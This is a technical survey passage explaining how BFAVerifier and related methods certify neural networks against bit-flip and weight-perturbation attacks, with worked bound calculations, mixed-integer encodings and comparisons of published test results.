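The entries for m = 1 are optimistic, because checks take longer on larger networks. Even so, checking single flips one by one is feasible for every network that Zhang and colleagues checked in full. Their largest test network, with 6.06 million parameters, has 48 million single flips, which would be slow to check but possible. But one of the language models that Abumandour and colleagues attack has 3.2 billion parameters, and storing each in 8 bits would give 26 billion single flips. Checking them at one second each would take 800 years, and verifying a region of inputs for such a model would take much longer than a second.

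With m = 2, checking every corruption one by one is impractical for all but the smallest networks. The smallest network that Zhang and colleagues test has 8,280 parameters and 2.2 billion pairs of single flips. Checking them all would take 70 years at one second per check, but less than a year at 13 milliseconds. Even at the faster rate, the pairs for the 129,900-parameter network would take about 230 years on one processor. With m = 3, the smallest network would take some 20,000 years at that rate.

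Pairs of flips must still be checked even if each flip has been proved safe on its own. If the margin is 1 and two flips each lower it by 0.6, either flip alone leaves a margin of 0.4, but together they bring it to −0.2.

A network with K parameters has C(K, 2) = K(K − 1)/2 pairs of parameters, so the growth from one corrupted parameter to two is quadratic in the size of the network, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as exponential. Their tool handles all the flips of one parameter together and then visits the parameters in turn. Extended directly to two corrupted parameters, it would have to visit 8.4 billion pairs in the 129,900-parameter network, which is already too many. They leave the problem of grouping those pairs to future work.

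## How can one calculation cover many flips and every input at once?

BFAVerifier covers all the flips in one parameter and all the inputs in a single calculation by letting the parameter range over an interval that contains every value a flip can give it. The interval also contains values that no flip can produce, so the analysis may fail to prove that a safe parameter is safe, but it can't miss a harmful flip.

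Zhang and colleagues run this analysis for each parameter in turn and list the ones it can't prove safe, the unknown parameters. If the list is empty, the network is certified. Otherwise, a slower second stage encodes the remaining flips exactly in a mixed-integer linear program and passes it to a general-purpose solver.

### Two linear bounds for each neuron

The first stage extends DeepPoly (Singh et al., 2019), which the naive method runs once per attack vector. DeepPoly splits each neuron into two steps, the weighted sum z and the output h = ReLU(z). For each step, it keeps lower and upper bounds that are linear functions of earlier values in the network, along with numeric lower and upper bounds, l and u.

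The sum z is already linear in the previous layer's outputs, so it is its own lower and upper bound. The bounds on h depend on the range of z.

| Range of z | Lower bound on h | Upper bound on h |
|---|---|---|
| l ≥ 0 (always on) | z | z |
| u ≤ 0 (always off) | 0 | 0 |
| l < 0 < u (can switch) | λz | u(z − l)/(u − l) |

For a neuron that can switch, the upper bound is the line that rises from 0 at z = l to u at z = u. The lower bound is the line λz, where DeepPoly sets λ to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. That is 1 when u is greater than −l and 0 when u is smaller. With λ = 1, the lower bound is negative wherever z is negative, even though a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

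To bound a value deep in the network, DeepPoly works backwards. For a lower bound, it replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its lower bound, and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its upper bound. It repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear function of the inputs, and the signs of its coefficients show which corner of the box gives the minimum.

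Working backwards keeps track of how neurons depend on the same inputs. Suppose an input x between 0.2 and 0.8 feeds two neurons that output x + 1 and x, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. Their separate ranges, 1.2 to 1.8 and 0.2 to 0.8, would allow a difference from 0.4 to 1.6, but substitution gives (x + 1) − x, which is exactly 1. DeepPoly bounds the margin in the same way. If the margin's lower limit is above zero, the network gives the right class throughout the region.

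### Bounding the weight and the ReLU together

DeepPoly needs every weight to be a constant. SymPoly, the extension by Zhang and colleagues, lets a weight w lie anywhere between two numbers w_l and w_u. When w multiplies a hidden neuron's output h, SymPoly must bound the product w·h. Because h is never negative, the product lies between w_l·h and w_u·h. Each of these is a constant times h, so SymPoly can bound them using DeepPoly's bounds on h, written L and U here.

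| Interval for w | Lower bound on w·h | Upper bound on w·h |
|---|---|---|
| w_l ≥ 0 | w_l·L | w_u·U |
| w_u ≤ 0 | w_l·U | w_u·L |
| w_l < 0 < w_u | w_l·U | w_u·U |

L and U swap places when the constant is negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the order.

SymPoly adds a node for w·h to the network, connects it to the receiving neuron with weight 1, and sets the old connection's weight to zero. DeepPoly's rules apply everywhere else. Zhang and colleagues report that one SymPoly analysis takes almost exactly as long as one DeepPoly check. If an attacker can flip up to four bits of an 8-bit weight, the weight has 162 possible corrupted values, and one or two SymPoly analyses may cover them all.

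Bounding h first and then multiplying by the interval for w would be simpler, but the bounds would be looser. The multiplication would use only the fact that h lies between L and U, and no other information about the ReLU. When λ = 1, L is negative for negative z, so the multiplication has to allow for a negative h, and the lowest product then comes from the largest weight. Suppose z runs from −1 to 3 and w from 1 to 5.

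| z | True lowest value of w·h | Bound from SymPoly | Bound from multiplying afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1 | −5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

SymPoly's lower bound is the line z, while the other method needs the line 2z − 3. The upper bounds are the same, and when λ = 0 the two methods agree.

SymPoly sometimes removes the false alarm described earlier, in which a neuron receives w·h and −3h, with w between 0 and 3, and appears to reach 0.9 although its true limit is zero. If the two neurons that output h are always on, h equals z, so SymPoly bounds w·h from above by 3z. The other term is −3z, so the two cancel and the computed limit is zero. If the two neurons can switch on or off, with z between −0.3 and 0.3, SymPoly bounds h between a lower line L and an upper line U. The upper bound on w·h is then 3U and the upper bound on −3h is −3L. These don't cancel because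 U and L are different lines, so the computed limit is still 0.9.

### Weights on inputs, and biases

An input, unlike a ReLU output, can be negative. If x is never negative in the region, as with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bounds on w·x are w_l·x and w_u·x. If x is never positive, the two swap. If x runs from a negative x_l to a positive x_u, SymPoly uses two slanted lines:

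lower bound = [(w_l·x_u − w_u·x_l)·x − x_l·x_u·(w_l − w_u)] / (x_u − x_l)

upper bound = [(w_u·x_u − w_l·x_l)·x + x_l·x_u·(w_l − w_u)] / (x_u − x_l)

The lower line passes through the lowest possible product at each end of the input's range, and the upper line through the highest. (The appendix by Zhang and colleagues swaps the two slopes, but their main text has them right.)

Biases are easier to handle than weights because they aren't multiplied by inputs. The lower bound on the sum uses the bias's smallest value and the upper bound uses its largest, and this step loses no precision.

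The small network from the first section, with both inputs between 0.75 and 1.25, shows how this works for a weight on an input. Memory holds the weight from input 2 to the first hidden neuron as 1101, or −3. One flip can turn it into −7, −4, −1 or 5, so the network uses −0.7, −0.4, −0.1 or 0.5 instead of −0.3. An interval from −0.7 to −0.1 covers the three negative values. Over that interval, the neuron receives at most

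−0.7·x₁ − 0.1·x₂ ≤ −0.7·0.75 − 0.1·0.75 = −0.6

so it stays off throughout the box. The margin is then the same as in the intact network, at least 0.107, and a single analysis has proved three flips harmless for every input in the box.

The fourth value, 0.5, needs its own analysis. The neuron now receives z = −0.7x₁ + 0.5x₂, which runs from −0.5 to 0.1, so the neuron can switch. DeepPoly's upper bound on its output h₁ is 0.1·(z + 0.5)/0.6, or (z + 0.5)/6. The second hidden neuron is always on, with h₂ = 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂, and the margin is −(13/7)h₁ + (1/7)h₂. Since h₁ has a negative coefficient, its upper bound goes into the formula:

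margin ≥ 0.2595·x₁ − 0.0548·x₂ − 0.1548

The lowest value in the box is about −0.029, at x₁ = 0.75 and x₂ = 1.25, so the analysis can't prove this flip safe. The bound is exact here, because the corrupted network does fail at that corner. DeepPoly and SymPoly would return the same "unknown" if the value were negative only because the bounds were loose.

### Splitting the interval

Wide intervals give loose bounds, and flipping the sign bit makes intervals especially wide. Flipping one bit of the 8-bit integer 85 can produce 84, 87, 81, 93, 69, 117, 21 or −43. A single interval covering all of these values would run from −43 to 117. Zhang and colleagues instead group the values by sign and take the smallest interval around each group, which gives one interval from 21 to 117 and another containing only −43.

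The tool can find the ends of these intervals without listing every flip. For a positive integer and up to n flips, clearing the n highest 1-bits gives the smallest non-negative value, and setting the n highest 0-bits below the sign bit gives the largest. To find the ends of the negative interval, it flips the sign bit and uses the other n − 1 flips in the same way. With n = 2, the intervals for 85 are 5 to 125 and −107 to −11.

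Zhang and colleagues justify the split by noting that SymPoly's bounds are looser when w can have either sign. For a weight on a hidden neuron, this is only a partial explanation. Cutting an interval from −5 to 5 exactly at zero gives two halves whose bounds together enclose the same set of products as the bounds for the whole. The gain comes from leaving out the gap between the groups, such as the one from −43 to 21, and from giving later layers a narrower range in each run. For a weight on an input that can be positive or negative, cutting at zero itself tightens the bounds. If both w and x run from −1 to 1, the true product at x = 0 is zero, but the unsplit bounds allow anything from −1 to 1 there, and the split narrows this to −0.5 to 0.5.

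When an interval is still too wide to prove, the tool splits it at the midpoint, shrinks each half to the range of the flipped values inside it, and tries again. It continues until it has proved every piece or failed on a single value.

The one-weight network has the margin 1 − w·ReLU(x − 0.5) for x between 0.2 and 0.8, and a single flip changes w from 1 to 0, 3, 5 or −7. The sum z = x − 0.5 runs from −0.3 to 0.3, so the neuron's output is at most 0.5·(z + 0.3), which reaches 0.3 at x = 0.8. For an interval of non-negative weights with upper end w_u, the margin is therefore at least 1 − 0.3·w_u. The search starts with the weight interval from 0 to 5.

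| Interval for w | Lower limit on the margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | −0.5 | unknown, so cut at 2.5 |
| 0 | 1 | proved |
| 3 to 5 | −0.5 | unknown, so cut at 4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | proved |
| 5 | −0.5 | unknown, with nothing left to cut |

A single unproved value is enough to put w on the list of unknown parameters, so the search stops there and never tries −7.

If the tool did try −7, the result would depend on how DeepPoly breaks the tie between λ = 0 and λ = 1, which leave the same area between the lines because u equals −l. The upper bound on w·h is now −7·λz. With λ = 0, the margin is at least 1, which proves the flip safe. With λ = 1, the bound on w·h reaches 2.1 at x = 0.2, so the lower limit on the margin drops to −1.1 and the harmless flip counts as unknown.

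Zhang and colleagues describe SymPoly as optimal among methods that give each neuron two fixed linear bounds. That is reasonable if a smaller area means a better bound, but as the tie shows, equal areas can lead to very different limits on the margin. For future work, they suggest tuning the lower bounds to the property being proved and using branch and bound, which treats a neuron's on and off cases separately.

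At worst, the search runs about twice as many analyses as checking the flips one by one. It analyzes all v values separately, plus up to v − 1 wider intervals that contain them. This happens only when every value is provable on its own but no wider interval is.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the search proved a few parameters safe that the naive method had left unknown, even though the search starts from wider intervals. They explain that the two methods compute different ranges for later neurons. A different range could help by changing DeepPoly's choice of λ. Suppose a neuron's sum runs from −0.3 to 0.31 and its outgoing weight is −7, as in the example above. DeepPoly picks λ = 1 and the proof fails. If a looser analysis widens the range to −0.35 to 0.31, DeepPoly picks λ = 0 and the proof succeeds.

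### Writing the attack as a mixed-integer program

A linear program is the problem of finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. In a mixed-integer linear program, some of the variables must be whole numbers, in this case 0 or 1. This makes the problem NP-hard in general, but solvers handle many large instances by fixing the 0/1 variables step by step and discarding choices that can't lead to a solution. Zhang and colleagues use Gurobi, a commercial solver.

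The program describes a successful attack, so any solution is a counterexample. It has variables for the input, every neuron and the flip. The input must lie within the region, and if it is an image, each pixel must also be between 0 and 1.

The flip is a choice from a list. Suppose w_i is an unknown parameter with S possible corrupted values, w_i¹ to w_i^S. Each of these values gets its own 0/1 variable δ, and the program uses the following in place of w_i:

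w̃_i = w_i + (w_i¹ − w_i)·δ_i¹ + … + (w_i^S − w_i)·δ_i^S

The δ variables must sum to 1 across all unknown parameters, so exactly one parameter changes, and it takes a value that bit flips can produce. With 50 unknown 8-bit parameters and up to four flips in one of them, the program has 50 × 162 = 8,100 δ variables. It can leave out the parameters that the first stage proved safe, because the attacker corrupts only one parameter. It also leaves out the intact network, which needs its own proof. But Zhang and colleagues test only regions where the intact network is already robust.

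For the neurons, they follow an encoding by Lomuscio and Maganti from 2017. The usual way to encode a ReLU that can switch is to add a 0/1 variable d and four inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·d, h ≤ z − l·(1 − d)

The constraints force h to equal z when d = 1 and zero when d = 0. This encoding is exact, unlike DeepPoly's two lines.

The last group of constraints requires the network to give a wrong answer. Each class other than the correct class g has a 0/1 variable that equals 1 exactly when that class scores higher than g or wins a tie with it. At least one of these variables must equal 1.

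One step is missing from the published description. When a neuron's output h passes through an unknown weight, the product w̃_i·h contains terms of the form δ·h. These multiply two variables, which a linear program doesn't allow. Neither the paper by Zhang and colleagues nor its appendix explains how they handle these terms. The standard method introduces a new variable p for each product. If h lies between 0 and some number H, the constraints are:

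0 ≤ p ≤ H·δ and h − H·(1 − δ) ≤ p ≤ h

When δ = 0, these constraints force p to be zero, and when δ = 1, they force p to equal h, so p is exactly δ·h. For a weight on an input, the constraints use the input's lower and upper limits. An unknown bias needs no new variable because it isn't multiplied by anything.

The limit H has to hold for every corruption the program covers, as well as for the intact network. Suppose a flip in an earlier layer pushes h above H. For a later weight that the attacker does not change, δ is 0, so the constraints require p to be both 0 and at least h − H, which is positive. No solution satisfies both, so the solver would miss a real attack and the tool would issue a false certificate. The same applies to the limits l and u in the ReLU encoding.

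In the one-weight network, the flipped values 0, 3, 5 and −7 get the variables δ₁ to δ₄. With p₁ to p₄ for the products, the margin becomes

1 − h + p₁ − 2p₂ − 4p₃ + 8p₄

and the program requires it to be negative. One solution sets δ₃ = 1 and x = 0.8. Then h and p₃ are both 0.3, and the margin is 1 − 0.3 − 1.2 = −0.5. This shows that changing w to 5 makes the network fail at x = 0.8. If the memory could not produce the value 5, δ₃ would drop out, and the program would have no solution. The margin would be at least 1 for the value 0, 0.1 for 3 and 1 for −7. That would certify the region, including the flip to −7 that an unlucky choice of λ leaves unknown.

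A solution gives one flip and one input. It doesn't show which other unknown parameters are vulnerable, so finding all the vulnerable ones would require further runs that exclude the flips already found. Zhang and colleagues point out that the list of unknown parameters is useful even without those runs. It contains every vulnerable parameter along with some false alarms, so protecting everything on the list protects all the vulnerable parameters.

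The two stages may share more information than the published algorithm shows. The algorithm's first stage passes on only the names of the unknown parameters, and the program then lists all their flipped values again. But Zhang and colleagues say the binary search gives each vulnerable parameter a tighter range of values, which makes the program smaller. Dropping the values already proved safe would do this, and in the one-weight network it would remove 0 and 3 from the program.

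### When the answer is final

The first stage is sound because its bounds contain every value the corrupted network can produce, but incomplete because they may contain other values too. Zhang and colleagues state a theorem, without proof, that the second stage is exact for ReLU networks, meaning that the property holds if and only if the program has no solution. On that basis, the two stages together are sound and complete when the attacker can corrupt one parameter.

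Completeness assumes unlimited time. With m = 1, the first stage runs in time polynomial in the size of the network, but the second stage still has to solve an NP-complete problem. If the solver reaches its time limit before finding a proof or a counterexample, the property remains undecided.

These guarantees also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Zhang and colleagues built SymPoly on GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, and used its option to keep the bounds sound despite rounding errors. They describe no similar safeguard for the solver in the second stage.

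### Sigmoid and tanh networks

Some networks use the sigmoid or the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) instead of ReLU. Both are smooth S-shaped curves, steepest at zero and flatter on either side. Zhang and colleagues extend SymPoly to these functions by bounding the weight and the curve together, again with two straight lines.

Suppose a sigmoid's input sum z ranges from 0 to 2, and its output is multiplied by a weight between 1 and 3. The sigmoid rises from 0.5 to 0.881 and its slope decreases over this range, so a straight line between its endpoints lies below the curve. Multiplying that line by the smallest weight, 1, gives a lower bound on the product. The upper bound is a line that passes through the largest product at z = 2, which is 3 × 0.881 = 2.64, and has a slope of 3 × 0.105, where 0.105 is the sigmoid's smallest slope on the range. At z = 0 this line gives 2.01, although the true maximum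 there is 1.5. Tanh needs separate rules because its output is negative when its input is below zero, and a larger positive weight then gives a lower product.

The second stage is no longer exact for sigmoid and tanh networks. No finite set of linear constraints with 0/1 variables can reproduce a smooth curve, so the program must approximate it with straight pieces. If the pieces enclose the curve, a program without a solution still proves safety, but a solution may use points off the curve and so be a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues therefore use only the first stage for these networks. That keeps the method sound, but the status of a parameter that SymPoly can't prove safe stays unknown.

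### Convolutional layers and other ways of storing weights

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image and uses the same weights at every position. In the illustration by Zhang and colleagues, a 2 × 2 filter fits in four positions on a 3 × 3 grid, so each weight is used in four calculations. Memory holds each weight only once, so flipping one of its bits changes all four calculations. The layer can be rewritten as an ordinary one with four copies of each weight, and because the copies always change together, the number of attack vectors doesn't grow.

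SymPoly loses precision, however, because it bounds each copy separately without tracking that they are equal. Suppose a flip can move a filter weight anywhere from 1 to 5, the weight multiplies two pixels that both have the value 1, and the next layer subtracts one product from the other. The true difference is always zero, but the separate bounds allow one copy to be 5 while the other is 1, so the computed difference ranges from −4 to 4. Zhang and colleagues expect a significant loss of precision on convolutional networks for this kind of reason, but they don't test any. The exact stage can avoid the problem by using the same δ variables for all the copies, but it would have to check more parameters because the first stage would prove fewer of them safe.

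Changing the storage format mainly changes the intervals. If layers use different bit-widths, the tool only has to compute each parameter's interval from its own width. The same method would presumably handle the 32-bit integer biases common in deployed networks, though with far wider intervals. For floating-point weights, a flip in the exponent can make the interval so wide that a proof seems unlikely. Zhang and colleagues leave that case to future work. They argue that attacks and testing are more informative for floating-point networks, because an attacker can almost always compromise them.

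### Two corrupted parameters

SymPoly's rules still work when several weights are intervals at the same time, so it can analyse any given pair of parameters. The intervals cover all the possible flips in that pair, but each pair still needs its own analysis, and the 129,900-parameter network has 8.4 billion pairs.

Analysing parameters in groups would shorten the list but loosen the bounds. Suppose a verifier divides the 129,900 parameters into 1,000 groups of about 130 and analyses every pair of groups together, treating all their parameters as intervals. Any two parameters then appear together in at least one of the 499,500 analyses, which is a manageable number. But each analysis allows about 260 parameters to change at once, when the attacker can change only two, so the bounds would probably be too loose to prove anything.

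In principle, the exact stage could easily be adapted to two flips by allowing up to two δ variables to equal 1, provided they belong to different parameters. But the program could no longer leave out a parameter just because the first stage had proved it safe on its own, since two flips that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Without a way to rule out pairs beforehand, adapting the single-flip program for the 129,900-parameter network would require a 0/1 variable for every stored bit, or 1,039,200 in all.

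## Do certificates against small weight changes also cover bit flips?

BFAVerifier lets one parameter vary over a wide interval and keeps the rest fixed. Most other certificates for changed weights let every weight in a layer change at once, but only slightly, so they cover rounding, analogue noise and some bit flips that change a weight slightly, but not the flips that attackers prefer, which cause large changes.

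Three of these methods work at a single input. *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Weng, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) looks for the largest range within which all the weights in a layer can shift without changing the predicted class. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for how much these shifts can lower the margin. *ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) computes the set of values that each layer can produce.

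Two other papers cover a region of inputs. *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) extends the formula to inputs that change together with the weights. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that searches for sets of weights that are safe for every input in the region.

| Method | What may change | By how much | Inputs covered |
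|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | every weight in one or more layers | a small range, the same for all weights in a layer | one |
| Tsai and colleagues, weights only | every weight in one or more layers | a small range for each layer | one |
| Zubair and colleagues | any chosen weights and biases | a separate interval for each, though the tests use one small range | one |
| Tsai and colleagues, weights and input | every weight in one layer or in all | a small range for each layer | a box around one input |
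| Wicker and colleagues | every weight and bias | a box scaled to each weight's spread | a region |
| Zhang and colleagues | one parameter by default | every value that the allowed flips can give it | a region |

### A small range for every weight

Suppose the input is fixed and only one layer changes. The layers before it still output the same values h₁, h₂, …, so a neuron in the changed layer receives a sum in which only the weights vary. If every weight can move by up to ε, the sum can move by at most

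ε·(|h₁| + |h₂| + …)

Weng and colleagues propagate this change through the later layers by bounding each ReLU between two straight lines, much as DeepPoly does. This gives a lower bound on the margin that falls as ε grows. Binary search then finds the largest ε that keeps the bound positive, which is the certified radius.

The certified radii are small, especially for layers far from the output. In a ten-layer MNIST network, the radius was 0.0083 for the last layer, 0.0003 for the ninth, 0.000026 for the eighth and 0.000002 for the seventh. Weng and colleagues compared these with an attack that changes one layer's weights so that the network misclassifies chosen images but classifies most others as before. The largest weight change was 0.073 when the attack targeted the last layer and 0.042 when it targeted the seventh. Both exceed the certified radii, so the certificates rule out neither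 attack.

From the last layer to the seventh, the certified radius falls by a factor of about 4,000, while the size of the attack falls by less than half. Weng and colleagues take the two sets of numbers as a sign that earlier layers are more fragile. But most of the drop in the radius probably comes from the bounds, which, as the researchers note, get looser with every layer they pass through.

The formula in the weights-only paper by Tsai and colleagues is quicker to compute. It multiplies the same sum by the largest absolute row sum of each later hidden layer, then by the total difference between the output weights of the two classes being compared. Because it uses absolute values throughout, positive and negative effects never cancel. If three later hidden layers each have a largest row sum of 5, the formula multiplies the error by 125 before it reaches the output.

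ModelStar keeps more information by describing the possible outputs of a layer as a star set, which is a centre point plus a list of directions, each multiplied by a variable, where the variables satisfy linear constraints. This description is exact for one input and one changed layer, but the later ReLU layers need a relaxation. A linear program then checks whether any point in the final set gives a wrong class.

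Zubair and colleagues tested a six-layer MNIST network, allowing each first-layer weight to change by 0.03% of the layer's weight range (the distance between its smallest and largest weights). ModelStar certified 189 of 200 images, compared with 52 for their own implementation of the method by Weng and colleagues. With two layers changing at once, ModelStar certified all 200 at some settings where the older method certified none. The paper's abstract reports a gain of "up to 60% more samples", which is smaller than either gap.

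Computation time rises quickly with the size of the network and of the weight change. VGG19, a large image classifier, has 103 million weights in its first fully connected layer. When all of these weights could change by 0.01% of the range, ModelStar certified 15 of 20 images and the older method certified 8. At 1%, ModelStar averaged two hours per image.

### One large change

Zubair and colleagues cite bit-level hardware failures and deliberate attacks among their motivations, but the ranges they certify are mostly smaller than the change a single bit flip causes. The weights in an 8-bit layer span at most 254 steps, so 0.03% of that range is at most 0.076 steps, while even the smallest flip moves a weight by 1 step.

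Widening the range to the 128 steps of a sign flip would make the certificate useless. No weight or bias in the layer is larger than 127 steps, so the range would include setting them all to zero. The network would then give the same answer for every input, so the certificate could hold for at most one class. In the output layer it could not hold for any class, because each parameter could still move at least one step past zero, which is enough to give a wrong class the highest score.

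The range fails because it lets so many weights change at once. Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs, each equal to 0.5. Flipping the sign bit of one weight changes that weight by 128 steps, which changes the neuron's sum by 128 × 0.5 = 64 steps. If all 100 weights can change by 128 steps, the sum can change by 6,400 steps, and every other neuron in the layer can change by as much at the same time.

The same arithmetic shows that a small range covers more than it seems to. Moving all 100 weights by 1.28 steps also changes the sum by 64. The rest of the network receives the same value either way, so a certificate for a range of 1.28 steps also covers the sign flip at that input. For a fully connected layer, a certificate for the range ε covers a change of size δ in weight j whenever

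δ·|h_j| ≤ ε·(|h₁| + |h₂| + …)

If the certificate covers a region, the inequality has to hold at every input in it.

The published ranges are too small for sign flips. Suppose an 8-bit network had the certificate that ModelStar gave the first layer of the MNIST network. The pixel values in a typical MNIST image add up to about 100 times the brightest one, so the certificate would cover a change of up to 7.6 steps in a weight on the brightest pixel. It would therefore cover a flip in any one of the three lowest bits, but not in the other five, including the sign bit.

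ModelStar could also handle a large flip directly, because it allows a separate interval for each weight. An analyst could widen the interval for one weight and hold the others fixed, as BFAVerifier does. Zubair and colleagues tested only uniform ranges because the older methods allow only those. For a single input, this approach would offer little advantage over running the network once per flip.

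### When the input changes too

When both weights and inputs vary, ModelStar has the same difficulty as other linear methods, because the product of a varying weight and a varying input is not linear. It encloses these products in a box, which loosens the result. Zubair and colleagues leave a better treatment of simultaneous weight and input changes to future work. Their ACAS Xu tests use only the midpoint of each input range specified in the safety rules.

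The joint formula by Tsai and colleagues accepts both kinds of change. It multiplies the error that arrives from the input by

(largest absolute row sum of the changed layer) + d·ε

where d is the number of inputs to the layer. The term d·ε again assumes that every weight in a row moves. With 100 inputs and a range wide enough for a sign flip, it adds 12,800 steps to the row sum, although the flip itself can add at most 128.

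Tsai and colleagues use the formula mainly to train more robust networks. They compared several training methods on a four-layer MNIST network. One was adversarial training, which repeatedly searches for the most damaging small changes to the training inputs and trains the network on the altered inputs. They attacked each trained network by following gradients for 100 steps, changing the input and the weights together. The adversarially trained network was at least as vulnerable to weight changes as an ordinary one. Training with a penalty based on the formula improved robustness to the combined attack.

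This result shows that a network can become more robust to changed inputs without becoming more robust to changed weights. It doesn't establish that adversarial training makes bit flips more dangerous, because it comes from one small network and an attack that made many small weight changes instead of a few large ones.

Wicker and colleagues come closest to the property that BFAVerifier checks, although for a different purpose. They study Bayesian neural networks, in which each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. Drawing a value for every weight gives an ordinary network, and they want a lower bound on the probability that a network drawn this way gives a safe output for every input in a region.

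The algorithm draws a set of weights and builds a box around it, wider for weights with a larger variance. It then passes the input region and the weight box through the network together, using either plain intervals or linear bounds. If every possible output is safe, it keeps the box. After many draws, it merges the boxes that overlap and adds up their probabilities.

For a network with 512 hidden neurons that gives aircraft vertical collision-avoidance advice, plain intervals gave lower bounds between 0.9701 and 0.9999 on four safety properties. Each property took between 26 seconds and just over two minutes. Linear bounds gave slightly better results but took about five times as long. On MNIST, Wicker and colleagues proved a probability above 0.9 for more than half of 100 images, using a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. But the regions were tiny, with a radius of 0.001 for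 networks with two hidden layers, which is about a quarter of one grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

Each box that the algorithm keeps certifies the network for every set of weights in the box and every input in the region. If a box contained all the flipped values, it would certify the network against those flips. But the boxes follow the probability distribution, which doesn't describe how an attacker changes weights. If a weight has a standard deviation of 5 steps, a sign flip moves it more than 25 standard deviations. The distribution gives such values almost no probability, so every sign flip could be harmful even with a bound of 0.9999.

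A later paper, *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), also looks for sets of weights that are provably unsafe, which gives an upper bound on the same probability. This bound has the same limitation, because it also depends on how probable the weights are.

### Adding noise to the weights

Randomised smoothing is a technique for certifying networks against changed inputs, and its mathematics applies equally well to weights. The operator runs many copies of the network on the same input, adds fresh random noise to the weights of each copy and takes a majority vote. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all possible copies vote for the winning class, the vote is the same after any weight change whose length is less than

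σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each weight. The length of a flip in one weight therefore doesn't depend on how many other weights there are, so this measure suits bit flips better than a uniform range does.

Sign flips are still too large to cover. With p = 0.99, the certified length is 2.33σ. Covering a flip that changes a weight by 1 step requires noise with a standard deviation of 0.43 steps, which most 8-bit networks should tolerate. For a sign flip, the standard deviation would have to be 55 steps in every weight, which would probably ruin the network.

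The noise can instead consist of random bit flips. If each stored bit flips with a small probability β, one extra flip by the attacker can't change the vote as long as the fraction of wrong copies is below about β/2. For the 129,900-parameter network with β = 1/10,000, each copy has about 104 random flips, and fewer than about one copy in 20,000 must be wrong. If a tester runs 60,000 copies and sees no wrong answers, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the network meets this condition. This takes far fewer runs than trying all 1,039,200 single flips.

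A single harmful flip is usually enough to make the certificate fail. That flip occurs in a fraction β of the copies, which is twice the permitted share of errors, so the certificate fails unless the other random flips undo the damage at least half the time. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to any single copy, so the operator has to keep running many copies after deployment. Certifying a region of inputs as well would require adding noise to the input.

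### Rounding, analogue noise and low-order flips

Certificates for small changes suit errors that affect every weight slightly, such as those from quantisation, which rounds each weight by up to half a step. In an 8-bit layer, half a step is at least 0.2% of the weight range. Zubair and colleagues also tested a convolutional MNIST network, changing one layer at a time. ModelStar certified all 20 test images for changes of up to 0.5% in the first layer and 0.2% in the second, but only about 0.03% to 0.05% in the next three. This is enough to cover 8-bit rounding in the first layer, borderline in the second, and well short in the other three. Quantising a whole network also rounds all its layers at once, which is harder to certify.

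Weng and colleagues use certified radii to guide quantisation. They compute the radius for 100 training images and limit how far quantisation moves the weights in each layer, usually to the median radius. On an eight-layer network that reads house numbers, this improved test accuracy by around 10% compared with quantisation without the limit. The limit doesn't certify the quantised network, since half the images have a radius smaller than the median.

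Analogue hardware has similar errors. Some chips store each weight as the conductance of a memristor, a component whose conductance can be adjusted but not set exactly. The chip writes a value, measures it and rewrites it until the error is within a tolerance. Zubair and colleagues suggest using certified ranges to choose that tolerance.

These certificates are most useful against bit flips when an attacker can reach many low-order bits. Flipping any combination of the k lowest bits moves a weight by at most 2^k − 1 steps, so a range of 1 step covers the lowest bit and a range of 3 steps covers the lowest two. The certificate holds even if the attacker flips those bits in every weight of the layer, whereas BFAVerifier's default limit is one parameter. The first layer of the convolutional network has 72 weights. If an 8-bit layer of that size spanned the full 254 steps and had the same 0.5%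 certificate, it would tolerate all 2^72 combinations of lowest-bit flips. Hardware could then protect only the higher bits of each weight and rely on such a certificate for the lowest ones.

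## How far have region certificates got in tests?

Almost all the evidence on certifying a region against bit flips comes from Zhang and colleagues' tests of BFAVerifier. They used networks that read MNIST digits and networks that give collision-avoidance advice in ACAS Xu.

The MNIST tests use 28 quantised networks, half with 4-bit parameters and half with 8-bit ones. The networks have three or five hidden layers of 10 to 1,024 neurons each. Each network is tested on 20 images, with three regions around each image, of radius 0, 2 and 4. The attacker can corrupt one parameter by flipping up to one, two or four bits in it. Each combination of network, region and flip limit is one task, so each network has 180 tasks. The time limit is normally one hour per task.

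Zhang and colleagues don't give the unit of the radius, but it is almost certainly one grey level on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Their equations scale pixels to lie between 0 and 1, where a radius of 2 would cover every possible image. A network that was robust in such a region would give the same answer for every image, which no useful classifier does, yet they report that the intact networks are robust in all of these regions. If so, a radius of 4 changes each pixel by at most 1.6% of the full range. Work on ordinary robustness for MNIST commonly uses radii of 10% to 30%.

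### Speed on a sample of parameters

Zhang and colleagues first compared interval analysis, the first stage of BFAVerifier, with the naive method, which runs DeepPoly once per attack vector. Because the networks have so many parameters, they tested only 100 random weights and up to 100 random biases from each layer. The times below are in GPU hours and cover all the MNIST networks of each bit-width.

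| Bits per parameter | Naive method | First stage | First stage without halving intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72.9 | 14.2 | 13.6 |
| 8 | 488.2 | 14.8 | 14.0 |

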